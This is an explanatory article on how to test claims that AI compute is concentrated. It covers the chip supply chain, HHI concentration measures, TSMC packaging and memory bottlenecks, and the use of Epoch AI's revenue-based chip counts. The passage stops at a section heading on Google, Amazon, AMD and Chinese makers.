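# How to test claims about the concentration of AI compute with data on chips, cloud providers and data centres

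## What is claimed about AI compute and how concentration is measured

AI compute is the calculating capacity of the processors that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence models. Training is the long computation that produces a model, and inference is running the finished model to answer requests. Both depend on AI chips, which are processors designed for this work, such as Nvidia's GPUs (graphics processing units), Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and Huawei's Ascend. A developer of a leading model typically needs tens of thousands of these chips, along with the buildings, cooling and electricity to run them, and few organisations can afford that. For this reason, people in AI policy debates often claim that a small number of companies or countries holds most of the world's AI compute.

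People draw different conclusions from the claim that AI compute is concentrated. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026) links the productivity gains that economists expect from AI to broad access to powerful, affordable tools, and so to competitive markets. On that view, concentration is a danger. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) see it as an opportunity as well. A government that wants to find out who is training a risky model, or to stop them, has only a few suppliers to watch. It can also find, count and withhold chips because they are physical objects, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy.

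### From chip design to trained model

Companies such as Nvidia design AI chips. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the large majority of the most advanced ones, printing their circuit patterns with extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML produces. Three firms, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, supply the fast memory that sits beside the processor, and advanced packaging joins the two. Assemblers build the finished chips into servers, which go into data centres. The servers' owner either keeps the capacity or rents it out as a cloud service, and developers use it to train models.

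Several companies work at more than one of these stages. Google designs TPUs, owns data centres, rents capacity to other developers and trains its own Gemini models. Anthropic, by contrast, mostly uses chips owned by Amazon and Google, according to *AI Chip Owners*, a public set of estimates from the research organisation Epoch AI. A claim about "the compute market" could refer to any of these stages, and the number of competitors differs widely between them.

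### Who says compute is concentrated, and who disagrees

Vipra and Myers West (2023), in *Computational Power and AI*, called compute "profoundly monopolized at key points in the supply chain". They argued that because demand for Nvidia's best chips exceeded supply in 2023, the companies that designed, made or had already bought those chips had market power. Start-ups needed credits or contracts from the large technology companies. Those that sold cloud services had heavy investments to recover, which gave them a motive to favour ever larger models and to make it hard for customers to leave. Vipra and Myers West concluded that this gives already dominant firms more economic and political power. In *Concentrated Industry Power Is Shaping AI* (2024), Myers West argued that the same small group had also set the direction in which the technology develops. A popular version of the claim appeared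 in a Fortune opinion piece (2026), which said of compute that "it belongs to very few people". Its writers built Gonka, a decentralised compute network, so they have something to gain if readers agree.

Some of the evidence from 2023 may reflect a sudden jump in demand rather than concentration. Vipra and Myers West recorded that Microsoft listed the availability of GPUs as a risk in its annual report and reportedly rationed its own hardware. A jump in demand could produce the same shortage in a market with fifty suppliers. The episode does show that Microsoft, itself a large owner of AI chips, depended on the firms further up the supply chain.

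The economist Anton Korinek and Vipra (2024) gave the argument a more formal basis in *Concentrating Intelligence*, a working paper that the journal *Economic Policy* published in 2025. Training a model is a large fixed cost and serving one more user is cheap, so a developer with more users can spread the training cost more widely. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that spending on compute for leading systems roughly tripled each year. If revenue grows more slowly than this cost, the market can support fewer and fewer developers and may tip towards one or two. Vertical integration can also concentrate the market. A firm that controls an input buys a developer, invests in it or signs an exclusive contract with it, and can then deny the input to the developer's rivals.

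Yet the same paper describes the market for models, as of November 2024, as fiercely competitive. Sixteen developers had overtaken the original GPT-4, whereas a year earlier OpenAI had led alone. Elon Musk's company xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding, so a newcomer with a great deal of money could still enter. Korinek and Vipra found the concentration in chips instead. They also warned that Microsoft, then OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, could use that position to stifle OpenAI. Within two years, Microsoft was no longer the exclusive provider and OpenAI depended on it less. Epoch AI names Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, a newer company that mainly rents out AI chips, as OpenAI's primary suppliers.

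Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, locates the concentration even further up the supply chain, in chip packaging, lithography and refined minerals, and finds that cloud services and the use of models are only moderately concentrated.

Sastry and colleagues call the supply chain for AI chips extremely concentrated, but they also write that control over computation is "fairly widely distributed". The statements are compatible only because "control" means something different in each. The second comes from a discussion of the risks of giving governments central authority over computing, and several cloud companies with many customers are indeed dispersed compared with a single regulator that could switch machines off.

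### How compute might turn into power

Writers on the concentration of AI compute borrow from both political science and economics, and ideas from one tradition are easier to test than ideas from the other. TRENDS Group's *The Compute Hierarchy* draws on Susan Strange, a scholar of international political economy, who used "structural power" to mean the capacity to set the framework within which others must act. Strange located this power in security, production, finance and knowledge, and TRENDS Group proposes compute as a fifth domain. In Strange's account, structural power needs no order or threat and often goes unnoticed, so a researcher who looks for abuses and finds none has not refuted the theory. It is hard to say what evidence would refute it.

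Economists use a narrower concept, foreclosure, in which the holder of a bottleneck denies rivals access to it. Foreclosure leaves traces, such as refused orders, exclusive contracts and worse terms for competitors. Akimitsu adds a rule for telling when a supplier's power should show in prices. A 1% rise in an input's price raises a product's unit cost by about θ × 1%, where θ is the input's share of that cost. If chips made up half the cost of a computing service, a 10% rise in chip prices would add about 5% to it. Doubling the price of an input that makes up a thousandth of the cost would add only 0.1%. Gallium, a metal used in tiny quantities in chips, is an input of this second kind, so its refiners can do harm only by withholding it.

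Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, whose work Akimitsu summarises, argued that a government with jurisdiction over the central points of a network can deny adversaries access and gather information from what flows through them. Luigi Zingales made a corresponding argument about companies, that market power gives them both the means and the motive to acquire political power, which then protects their market power. Sastry and colleagues observed in 2024 that the existing compute providers did not seem to be using their position for political or ideological ends, though they left open that this could change. Market-share data cannot settle whether providers use their position this way, because that depends on their conduct.

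### Five relations between a company and a chip

A claim about who "controls" AI compute could name any of several organisations involved with the same chip, each of which can do something with it that the others cannot. For example, Nvidia might design a chip that TSMC fabricates. A cloud company might buy it with borrowed money, with the chip as security for the loan, and rent it to OpenAI to train a model. The chip might be housed in an Ohio building owned by a property developer.

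| Relation | Question | What the holder can do |
|---|---|---|
| Making | Who designed and fabricated the chip? | Limit supply, set the price, choose among buyers |
| Owning | Whose property is it? | Keep the capacity, rent it out or sell the chip |
| Financing | Whose money paid for it? | Collect payments, and claim the chip on default if the loan is secured on it |
| Using | Whose models run on it? | Train and serve models for as long as the contract allows |
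| Hosting | Where does it stand, and who runs the building? | Supply or cut off power and access; the local state can apply its laws |

The most common mistake is to confuse owning compute with using it. Epoch AI attributes rented chips to the cloud company that owns them, so OpenAI and Anthropic, which own very little of the compute they use, barely appear in its count. Google's total should not be read as the compute behind Gemini, because it includes chips that run advertising and search and chips rented to outside customers, as well as those that serve Google DeepMind.

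Financing also complicates ownership. Vipra and Myers West noted that CoreWeave raised $2.3 billion of debt in 2023 by pledging its Nvidia H100 chips as collateral. Other projects use a special-purpose vehicle, a separate company set up to own and finance one asset, which outside investors may partly own. Epoch AI lists some of xAI's data centres and Meta's planned Hyperion site as examples of joint ownership. It still assigns this compute to the technology company, and tells readers not to use its figures for financial analysis. This method is sensible for identifying who directs the machines, but misleading about who loses money when demand falls.

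An American company may build data centres in the Gulf or Europe, and a Chinese company may rent capacity outside China. National totals that count compute by company headquarters can therefore differ from those that count it by data centre location, even when both are correct.

### The concentration ratio and the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index

Once the relation is fixed, two simple measures describe how unequal the holdings are. The concentration ratio is the combined share of the largest few holders, for example the top three or the top five. The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, or HHI, is the sum of the squares of all the shares, in percentage points:

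HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

It runs from near 0, for a market of very many small holders, to 10,000, for a single holder with 100%. Squaring makes large holders count for more than their share. Here is an invented market of six:

| Holder | Share (%) | Share squared |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 900 |
| B | 25 | 625 |
| C | 15 | 225 |
| D | 12 | 144 |
| E | 10 | 100 |
| F | 8 | 64 |
| Total | 100 | 2,058 |

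The top three hold 70%, the top five hold 92%, and the HHI is 2,058. Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the number of equal-sized holders that would produce the same value, here about 4.9. The top-five share doesn't show how evenly compute is divided among those five. If one company had 60% and five others had 8% each, the top five would still hold 92%, but the HHI would be 3,920, equivalent to about 2.6 equal-sized holders.

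The HHI has its own weakness because it requires every holder's share, and data on AI chips rarely include them all. Suppose a source lists A, B and C and puts the remaining 30% under "other". The three named holders contribute 900 + 625 + 225 = 1,750. If the remainder consists of countless tiny owners, it adds almost nothing to that total. If it is a single company, it adds 30² = 900 and the HHI reaches 2,650. Outside knowledge can narrow this range. If no owner in the remainder is larger than C, the HHI is highest when two owners hold 15% each, which adds 450 and brings it to 2,200. The true figure in the invented market, 2,058, lies inside both ranges.

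Some of the "other" chips may belong to a named company through a subsidiary or a partly owned entity. If all 30% belonged to A, A would hold 60% and the HHI would be 3,600 + 625 + 225 = 4,450.

Akimitsu does not square the unresolved remainder and presents the result as a lower bound, which is fair if readers remember that this is a convention. The problem is significant for AI chips because Epoch AI lists a significant minority of the world's compute under "Other". It also groups the chips of all Chinese companies under one heading, and squaring that share as though it belonged to a single firm would overstate the index.

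The usual standard comes from the 2023 merger guidelines of the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission, which treat a market with an HHI above 1,800 as highly concentrated. The 2010 edition had set the threshold at 2,500. The Trump administration kept the 2023 guidelines, as the law firm Covington reported in *Considering judicial treatment of the 2023 merger guidelines* (2025), and Mondaq's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026), a review of the third quarter of 2026, still applies them. In the invented market, the HHI could be anywhere from 1,750 to 2,650, so an analyst with that source could not tell whether the market is highly concentrated under the 2023 guidelines.

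The agencies use the 1,800 threshold to decide which mergers to examine more closely, and crossing it is not illegal. They apply it only after defining a market, meaning a set of products among which buyers can switch. The world's installed AI chips are not obviously a market in that sense, because many of them serve their owners' products and nobody else can rent them.

Economists have argued more broadly that concentration does not prove market power. Akimitsu summarises two 2019 articles from the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*. In one, Carl Shapiro argued that broad or national figures may not correspond to any real market, and that even in a well-defined market, a firm's share can rise because it is efficient and winning customers. In the other, Steven Berry and colleagues warned against inferring market power directly from concentration and called for studies of individual industries.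 Redrawing a market's boundaries can even reverse the trend. Research that Akimitsu cites found that concentration in American product markets rose nationally between 1990 and 2014 but fell locally.

Akimitsu answers that the stages of the AI supply chain escape this objection because each is a single step for which buyers have no substitute. This is persuasive for lithography machines, since chipmakers can buy extreme-ultraviolet machines from only one supplier. It is less persuasive for the cloud. The cloud index is based on revenue from all kinds of cloud infrastructure, which Akimitsu labels a proxy for computing capacity. But a customer who wants eight GPUs for a week has a different set of suppliers to choose from than a developer who wants fifty thousand linked together for months, so a single cloud HHI doesn't describe either buyer's options well.

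### Comparing unlike chips

Comparing shares also requires a common unit. A chip count gives an old processor the same weight as a new one, so analysts convert chips to H100-equivalents (H100e), named after the Nvidia H100. Epoch AI divides the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform each second by the figure for an H100, then multiplies by the number of chips. If a chip does not support numbers at 8-bit precision, Epoch AI uses the 16-bit figure instead. Google's TPUv7 is equivalent to about 2.3 H100s, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e.

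The choice of unit can change the measured concentration. If one company has a million H100s and another has a million TPUv7s, each has half the chips and the HHI is 5,000. In H100e, the split is 30% to 70% and the HHI is about 5,780.

H100e measures only peak performance. Actual output also depends on memory, the speed of the connections between chips and how well the software keeps them busy, and H100e counts an idle chip the same as a working one. Electrical power is another measure, useful for data centres because researchers can often learn the size of the power supply but not the model of chip. Power figures also need adjusting. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre typically draws about twice the rated power of its chips, because servers, networks and cooling use the rest.

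### Evidence, and what a testable claim must state

Three kinds of evidence bear on these questions. Archival records, such as company filings, building permits, loan agreements and dated satellite images, can establish that a particular company bought, pledged or switched on a particular asset, but not how much exists in total. Quantitative estimates, like Epoch AI's, cover total stocks of compute and how they are divided, but they rely on assumptions about what companies do not disclose. Ownership maps trace links between organisations. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) describes a large one, built by running automated searches on 36 model developers and using a language model to extract supply, investment and ownership relationships from more than 13,000 public documents. Such a map can reveal that a chip supplier also invests in its customer, which market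 shares would not show. But it misses private deals, its coverage is densest around the developers with which the search began, and a much-reported contract is not necessarily a large one.

This evidence can't be used to test the claim that "a few companies control AI compute" until the claim is made more specific. A testable version specifies the holders, their relation to the compute, the unit of measurement, the total used to calculate shares, the date and the finding that would refute it. Omitting the total is especially misleading. Korinek and Vipra report an estimate from early 2024 that Nvidia had 98% of the market for data-centre GPUs, while Akimitsu gives a single firm about 86% of AI accelerators in 2025. Some of the difference may be due to the different dates, but Google's TPUs are not GPUs, so a total that includes only GPUs leaves out one of Nvidia's main competitors.

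Google's claim that 70% of generative-AI start-ups use its cloud has several of these problems, and Vipra and Myers West, who quote it, advise readers to treat it skeptically. The figure is a share of start-ups, so a firm that rents one chip counts as much as a firm that rents ten thousand. Because a start-up can use several clouds, Amazon and Microsoft could each report 70% as well.

An example of a complete claim is that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned more than half of the world's AI compute, measured in H100e, at the end of 2025. A count that put their joint share, with its whole error range, below 50% would refute this claim. So would proof that the total had missed a very large stock of chips owned by others. Evidence that OpenAI runs its models on many of the five companies' chips, that banks financed the chips, or that the chips are in Malaysia would not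 affect the claim, because it is only about who owns them.

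## Whether chip manufacturing is the most concentrated stage

In a preprint of August 2026, Akimitsu calculated an HHI for most stages between a mine and a finished AI model. The index is about 1,150 for the use of models and 1,410 for cloud services. It rises to 4,174 for high-bandwidth memory, 8,100 for advanced packaging and 10,000, the maximum, for the machines that print the most advanced chips. Akimitsu concludes that the debate about competition in AI has focused on the wrong end of the supply chain. Other records support the claim that a few chip-making steps are far more concentrated than cloud services, but not the claim that concentration keeps rising all the way back to the mine.

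### Why an AI chip needs each stage

A chip starts as a silicon wafer. Lithography machines project the circuit pattern onto it layer by layer, using extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light for the finest patterns. The wafer yields dozens of dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic.

Ordinary memory is too slow to keep an AI processor constantly supplied with data, so AI chips use stacks of memory dies known as high-bandwidth memory (HBM). TSMC's packaging technology, CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), places the processor and the memory stacks side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections between the processor and the memory. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) adds that packaging affects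 power use, heat and how many of the expensive dies end up in a working product.

### Where the numbers come from

Akimitsu sorts evidence into four tiers. A "measured" figure comes from a primary count or official statistic, and a "derived" figure is calculated from measured parts. A "modeled" figure is an estimate with stated assumptions, and a "proxy" is a substitute for the quantity of interest.

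| Stage | HHI | Source of the shares | Holders | Akimitsu's view of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model usage | about 1,150 | OpenRouter, 20 July 2026 | Firms | Proxy |
| Cloud | 1,410 | Synergy Research Group, 2025 | Firms | Proxy |
| High-bandwidth memory | 4,174 | Counterpoint Research, 2025 | Firms | Analyst estimate |
| Advanced packaging | 8,100 | TrendForce, 2025 | Firms | Analyst estimate |
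| EUV lithography | about 10,000 | ASML's position as sole supplier | Firms | True by construction |
| Cobalt refining | 6,241 | Cobalt Institute, 2024 | Countries | Modeled |
| Gallium production | 9,804 | US Geological Survey, 2025 estimate | Countries | Measured shares |

The figure for model usage is the weakest. OpenRouter passes software developers' requests on to models from many companies. It attracts people who want to switch between models, and it leaves out everyone who uses ChatGPT directly or has a contract with a model developer. Chinese models that anyone can download accounted for about 66% of its activity in July 2026, and there is no reason to assume their share is the same elsewhere. Akimitsu's alternative is an index of about 490 for 2025, based on how many frontier models each developer released, but it counts every model equally regardless of how many people use it.

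The packaging figure of 8,100 is the square of TSMC's 90% share and leaves out all other firms. The figures for cobalt refining (79²), graphite processing (93²) and rare-earth processing (90²) are calculated the same way. The omission makes little difference for packaging, where the index would rise only to 8,200 if one rival held the other 10%. An error in TSMC's share would matter more, since a share of 85% gives 7,225 and a share of 95% gives 9,025. Even so, packaging would score lower than memory only if TSMC's share were below about 65%, and the index would stay above the 1,800 threshold as long as TSMC held at least 43%.

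For memory, Akimitsu reports that the leading firm holds about 57%. Squaring that share gives 3,249, which leaves 925 of the index for the other two suppliers. They share the remaining 43% of the market, and the only whole percentages that fit are 22 and 21 (22² + 21² = 925). The memory index therefore appears to use the shares of all three firms.

### Counting firms and counting countries

Akimitsu's mineral figures measure concentration by country, while the chip figures measure it by company. This difference is large enough to change the ranking. When Akimitsu groups frontier models by the developer's nationality, the index for model releases rises from about 500 to 5,539, although the 2026 figure covers only 23 models. Grouping memory makers by headquarters raises their index from 4,174 to about 6,600, because SK Hynix and Samsung are both South Korean, while Micron is American.

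Converting in the other direction, from country to firm, would lower the score for gallium. China produces about 99% of the world's primary gallium. If ten Chinese companies of equal size produced it, the index by firm would be about 980. The country is still the right unit for studying export bans, because Beijing can restrict all ten companies at once. It put gallium under export licensing in 2023 and banned exports to the United States in 2024. But a score of 9,804 for a country and a score of 8,100 for a company measure different kinds of power, so ranking one above the other means little.

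Among the stages that Akimitsu measures by firm, concentration rises from models to cloud, chip-design software (2,030), memory, packaging and lithography. Other upstream steps fit this pattern less well. Five firms hold 90% of the market for silicon wafers, which Akimitsu describes as close to a chokepoint, but if their shares were equal they would contribute only 1,620 to the index. Copper mining, at the far end of the chain, scores 1,206 even when measured by country, lower than cloud services. Concentration peaks at a few steps in the middle of the chain and at the refining of certain minerals.

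The records on each step give uneven support to Akimitsu's defence that buyers have no substitute for any of them.

### TSMC's share of chip fabrication

Akimitsu gives no firm-level index for fabrication itself, only a figure of 92% for Taiwan's share of leading-edge production. That figure comes from a 2021 report by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University. It is out of date as a measure of location, because TSMC began volume production of 4-nanometre chips in Arizona in late 2024. (Node names such as "4-nanometre" now label generations of technology, and smaller numbers are newer.)

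TSMC held 40% of what it calls the "Foundry 2.0" market in 2025, up from 34% in 2024, according to its annual report. This market includes packaging, testing, mask-making and companies that make their own non-memory chips, as well as the traditional business of making chips for others. Using the traditional definition, TrendForce put TSMC's share at 69.9%, with Samsung second at 7.2%, Focus Taiwan reported.

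Both shares are based on nearly the same TSMC revenue. TSMC estimates the broad market at $305 billion, and 40% of that is $122 billion. TrendForce puts TSMC's revenue at $122.5 billion, which implies a total market of about $175 billion. TSMC's consolidated accounts record revenue of NT$3,809 billion, which is consistent with both figures, so the shares differ only because they include different competitors in the market.

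| Market | TSMC's share | Share squared |
|---|---|---|
| Foundry 2.0 (TSMC's definition) | 40% | 1,600 |
| Making chips for other companies (TrendForce) | 69.9% | 4,886 |
| Capacity for 5-nanometre chips and newer (Epoch AI) | about 90% | 8,100 |

The last row fits AI chips best. Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, the four largest American designers of AI chips, all use TSMC's 3-nanometre or 5-nanometre generations for their current products. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which documents its estimates of chip components, uses a range of 85% to 95% for TSMC's share because analysts' usual figure of 90% may include older 7-nanometre capacity. Designers of AI chips cannot use most of what TSMC's broader definition includes, though that definition may, as TSMC says, better reflect the market it can serve.

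But fabrication was not the tightest constraint on AI chips in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the four designers used about 10% of the advanced wafers in 2025. Most of the rest went into phones, computers and networking equipment, so an AI company that needed more wafers could outbid a phone maker.

### Packaging and TSMC's customers

The 90% figure for packaging is difficult to check because TSMC does not disclose its packaging capacity. Its annual report gives wafer-making capacity as more than 17 million wafers in 2025, and the minutes of its 2026 shareholder meeting give shipments of 15.0 million, up from 12.9 million in 2024, but neither figure separates out CoWoS packaging.

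Epoch AI estimates CoWoS capacity from industry analysts' benchmarks, which put it at 35,000 to 40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 and 65,000 to 75,000 a year later. Epoch AI assumes a steady rise in between, so the low benchmarks give about 600,000 wafers for 2025 and the high ones about 690,000. It estimates that the four designers used about 87% of this capacity. For the same consumption, their share would be roughly 94% with the low benchmarks and 81% with the high ones. TrendForce is a source both for these benchmarks and for Akimitsu's 90%, so the figures are not fully independent.

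TSMC's revenue offers only a rough check on Epoch AI's estimates of CoWoS capacity and price. The German technology site heise calculated in *Chip manufacturing* that about 85% of the company's revenue came from making chips and most of the rest from advanced packaging. Revenue was $33.7 billion in the fourth quarter of 2025, so the part that did not come from making chips was about $5 billion. Epoch AI's estimates imply CoWoS sales of $2.4 billion to $3.4 billion in that quarter. They are therefore plausible, but other services account for a good part of the $5 billion, and TSMC's accounts do not show how much.

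TSMC's accounts disclose large customers without naming them. "Client A" supplied 19% of TSMC's revenue in 2025, or $23.2 billion, up from 12% a year earlier, according to a Taiwan News article that user nl (2026) reposted on the SemiWiki forum. The article identified the client as Nvidia because Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had said that his company was now TSMC's largest customer.

Even once client A is identified, the amount it paid is a poor guide to spending on AI chips. Epoch AI's share and price estimates imply that Nvidia's AI chips used roughly $5 billion of advanced wafers and $4.5 billion to $6.5 billion of packaging in 2025. Together, that is at most about half of what client A paid. Nvidia also designs gaming, networking and general-purpose processors, which may explain much of the difference, but Epoch AI's estimates could also be too low.

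TSMC's results for the third quarter of 2026, published on 15 October, do not show whether chip manufacturing is the most concentrated stage. High-performance computing made up 68% of revenue, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*, but TSMC includes PCs and game consoles in that category. At the investor conference that day, the company's finance chief promised enough CoWoS capacity to meet customers' demand, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026).

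Analysts also asked about EMIB, a competing packaging technology that Intel sells. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, replied that CoWoS was still customers' first choice. He conceded that competitors had attractive offers on some cost terms, according to a Chinese-language summary of the conference (United Daily News, 2026). This weakens Akimitsu's defence a little. A designer cannot easily move a finished product from CoWoS to EMIB, but it may be able to choose between them for the next one.

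How the market is defined also matters here. An undated overview by MacroPolo, a think tank, lists ASE, Amkor and JCET as the dominant firms in packaging and testing and leaves out TSMC, but it covers all kinds of chips, most of which do not need CoWoS. If the market is defined as CoWoS alone, which is TSMC's own technology, TSMC has nearly all of it by definition. The 90% figure is informative only if the market includes every method that could package a leading AI chip.

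### Memory became scarcer than packaging

A high HHI does not show which component limits production. Epoch AI estimates that the four designers used 98% of CoWoS capacity in the last quarter of 2024 and 99% in the first quarter of 2025. TSMC then expanded, and the figure had fallen to 84% by the end of 2025. TSMC was still dominant, but packaging was easier to get.

Memory became the bottleneck instead, though its HHI was about half as high. The four designers' share of high-bandwidth memory by value rose from about 66% in 2024 to about 90% in 2025, and Nvidia alone took 69%. In another Epoch AI analysis, which assumes different manufacturing delays, the four designers' share is above 90% for both memory and packaging.

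Part of the increase came from new US export controls. Samsung shipped an estimated $1.4 billion of HBM to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone, before the controls closed that market and left more for American designers. By 2026 HBM was so scarce that large customers had reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix.

Memory makers' disclosures allow a partial check on Counterpoint's market shares. Micron reported nearly $2 billion of HBM revenue for the quarter that ended in August 2025. That is about $8 billion a year, or 23% of Micron's $35 billion estimate for the whole 2025 market. Counterpoint's figures imply a similar share, 21% or 22%, but both numbers in this check come from Micron, and its sales were still growing. SK Hynix disclosed HBM's share of its revenue from DRAM, the class of memory chip that includes HBM, for some quarters, including 40% for the last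 quarter of 2024. Epoch AI divides such figures by Counterpoint's market shares to estimate the total market, so its estimate cannot be used to test those shares.

Memory is highly concentrated whatever the three suppliers' exact market shares, because the HHI for three firms cannot be lower than 3,333, the value when their shares are equal.

Memory is also an exception to Akimitsu's point that a price rise upstream barely changes the cost of the product, though the point holds for gallium. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) made up about two-thirds of the component cost of the four designers' chips by the end of 2025, so a 10% rise in its price would add 6–7% to that cost. HBM suppliers can therefore do harm by raising prices as well as by withholding supply.

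### Lithography

ASML's monopoly on EUV machines is the most certain entry in Akimitsu's table, but company accounts add less evidence for it than for any other entry. ASML reports how many systems of each type it sells, which helps to estimate how fast chipmakers can expand. These sales figures cannot test the concentration score of 10,000, because that score depends on there being no other supplier.

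Chipmakers can produce AI processors without EUV machines, but the chips are less advanced than TSMC's. Export controls keep the machines out of China, where the chipmaker SMIC has used older lithography equipment to make 7-nanometre chips, including Huawei's Ascend AI processors. This is an option for a government that will accept weaker and more expensive chips, but a company that wants to match Nvidia's current chips still needs ASML's EUV machines.

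### What customs data can and cannot separate

Trade statistics are official records of goods that crossed a border, and they could in principle confirm where chips and servers come from. Most countries classify goods with the Harmonized System, whose first six digits are the same everywhere. Several of its codes are relevant to AI hardware:

| Code | What it covers | What it mixes together |
|---|---|---|
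| 8471.50 | Processing units, including many servers | AI servers and ordinary servers |
| 8471.80 | Other computer units | Some accelerator cards and unrelated equipment |
| 8473.30 | Computer parts | GPU boards and other components |
| 8542.31 | Processor chips | AI chips and every other processor |
| 8542.32 | Memory chips | HBM and ordinary memory |
| 8486.20 | Chip-making machines | EUV machines and other equipment |

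Taiwan and the United States add their own digits to international customs codes. These digits can narrow a category by the product's form, but a code for servers still does not identify the AI chip inside. A shipment's value is also a poor guide to its contents. At hypothetical prices, a $3 million shipment could contain ten AI servers at $300,000 each or 300 ordinary servers at $10,000 each.

The same component can also appear in trade statistics several times. HBM might leave South Korea for Taiwan as memory, leave Taiwan inside a GPU board and enter the United States from Mexico inside a server. Adding up the three shipments would count it three times, and American import data would list the last one as coming from Mexico. Nvidia names Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet among its manufacturing contractors in its annual report, so assembly by another company, sometimes in another country, is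 routine. Published totals also leave out the names of the exporter and the final owner. A jump in Taiwan's server exports is good evidence that the trade is growing, but it can't be used to work out TSMC's share of packaging or Nvidia's share of the servers.

### The missing record

Data on packaging output by customer would settle most of the remaining uncertainty. TSMC would have to publish the number of CoWoS wafers it completed each quarter for each chip designer, along with any work it passed to subcontractors. Intel, ASE and Amkor would have to do the same for packaging that joins processors to HBM. Dividing TSMC's output by the total would replace the 90% estimate with a measured share, and the customer figures would replace Epoch AI's estimates of who used the capacity. A few years of such data would also show whether designers who could not get enough CoWoS in late 2024 moved any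 of their next chips to a TSMC rival, which is the most direct test of Akimitsu's claim that they cannot switch.

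## Counting AI chips from company accounts

TSMC keeps its output for each customer private, but the companies that sell AI chips publish their revenue. Epoch AI divides that revenue by estimated prices to work out how many chips each designer has sold. Its researchers You, Somala and Edelman maintain the resulting dataset, AI Chip Sales, and describe it in *AI Chip Sales Documentation*. The dataset provides the world total needed to calculate any company's share of AI compute.

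### From revenue to chips

The calculation for Nvidia starts with its data-centre division, which until early 2026 reported compute and networking revenue separately. Compute was 80–85% of the division's sales. It covers GPUs and the other processors sold with them, plus a little software and cloud rental, so Epoch AI counts 95–99% of it as hardware. The rest is one line of arithmetic for each chip generation and quarter:

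chips sold = compute revenue × hardware share × generation's share ÷ average price

Nvidia doesn't regularly publish each chip generation's share of revenue, but its executives discuss the shares when they present results. They said that Blackwell, the generation after the H100, had sales of $11 billion in the quarter that ended in January 2025 and made up "nearly 70%" of compute revenue in the next quarter. The H20, a weakened chip for the Chinese market, brought in $4.6 billion that spring, which is roughly 400,000 chips at about $11,400 each. Epoch AI's lowest and highest prices for the H20, $10,000 and $13,000, give a range of 350,000 to 460,000 chips.

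Price is the weakest input, because large buyers negotiate in private. CNBC reported in March 2024 that analysts' estimates for the H100 ranged from $25,000 to $40,000. Six months later, the Financial Times quoted the research firm SemiAnalysis, which put the price at $20,000 to $23,000 after recent cuts. Public listings came to about $35,000 per GPU, but that included the rest of the server. Epoch AI estimates $27,000 to $35,000 for 2023, falling to $22,000 to $30,000 for 2025.

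Some of this spread comes from confusing a chip with a server. By one estimate, a server with eight H100s sold for 38% more than the eight GPUs alone. If Nvidia sold every chip inside a finished server, dividing its revenue by the price of a bare GPU would overstate the count by 38%. But according to a 2023 estimate, Nvidia's own servers made up only about 20% of its data-centre revenue, because firms such as Dell and Supermicro assemble most of the others. The non-GPU parts of Nvidia's servers would then account for about 5.5% of that revenue (0.20 × 0.38 ÷ 1.38), which is small compared with the uncertainty about prices.

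### Testing the method against Nvidia's own totals

In late 2025 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive at the time, said that the company had sold 4 million Hopper GPUs, the generation that includes the H100 and H200, for $100 billion by October 2025, excluding China. That is an average of $25,000 per chip, which can be used to check chip counts estimated from company accounts.

Epoch AI's revenue split gives a different total for the same chips, about $126 billion:

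| Assumption | Calculation | Hopper chips |
|---|---|---|
| Huang's average price | $126 billion ÷ $25,000 | 5.0 million |
| Average price of about $30,000 | $126 billion ÷ $30,000 | 4.2 million |
| Huang's own count | – | 4 million |

A chief executive might round 4.2 million down to 4 million, but probably not 5 million. Epoch AI therefore prefers the higher price, and its full model, which varies the price by year, gives 4.3 million. This leaves $26 billion of revenue unexplained. Huang may have rounded $126 billion to $100 billion. Sales of the L40, a lesser data-centre GPU that the model leaves out, could account for a few billion, and server parts and software for some more.

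The agreement between Epoch AI's Hopper estimate and Huang's count is weaker evidence than it would be if the two were independent. Epoch AI raised its price ranges for 2024 and 2025 partly because of Huang's announcement.

Blackwell is a better test, and the model does worse on it. The model estimates 2.54 million chips by October 2025, made up of 1.6 million B200s and 940,000 of the newer B300s. Huang's figure was 3 million, which his slide showed as 6 million because he counted the two pieces of silicon in each package as separate GPUs. Rounding can't explain the difference, since 2.54 million packages contain about 5 million pieces of silicon and he claimed 6 million.

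Epoch AI offers three possible explanations. It may have assigned some Blackwell revenue to Hopper, its Blackwell prices may be too high, or Nvidia may have sold many of the cheaper variants, such as the B100, which Epoch AI priced as top-end chips.

The model has 300,000 more Hoppers than Huang's total. At the 2025 price of about $25,600, they account for $7.7 billion, enough to buy only about 200,000 Blackwells, which is less than half of the shortfall. The Blackwell price has to explain the rest. Multiplying the modelled B200s and B300s by the middle of their price ranges gives about $100 billion of Blackwell revenue, or $39,000 per chip. Adding the $7.7 billion and dividing by the 3 million chips sold lowers the average to about $36,000. That is within Epoch AI's range of $33,000 to $42,000 for a B200 and a little below its range for a B300, so errors in the Hopper count and the Blackwell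 price could together explain the mismatch without either being very large.

If cheaper variants explain the underestimate, it was larger for the number of chips than for computing capacity, because the B100 is also less powerful.

### Google, Amazon, AMD and the Chinese makers

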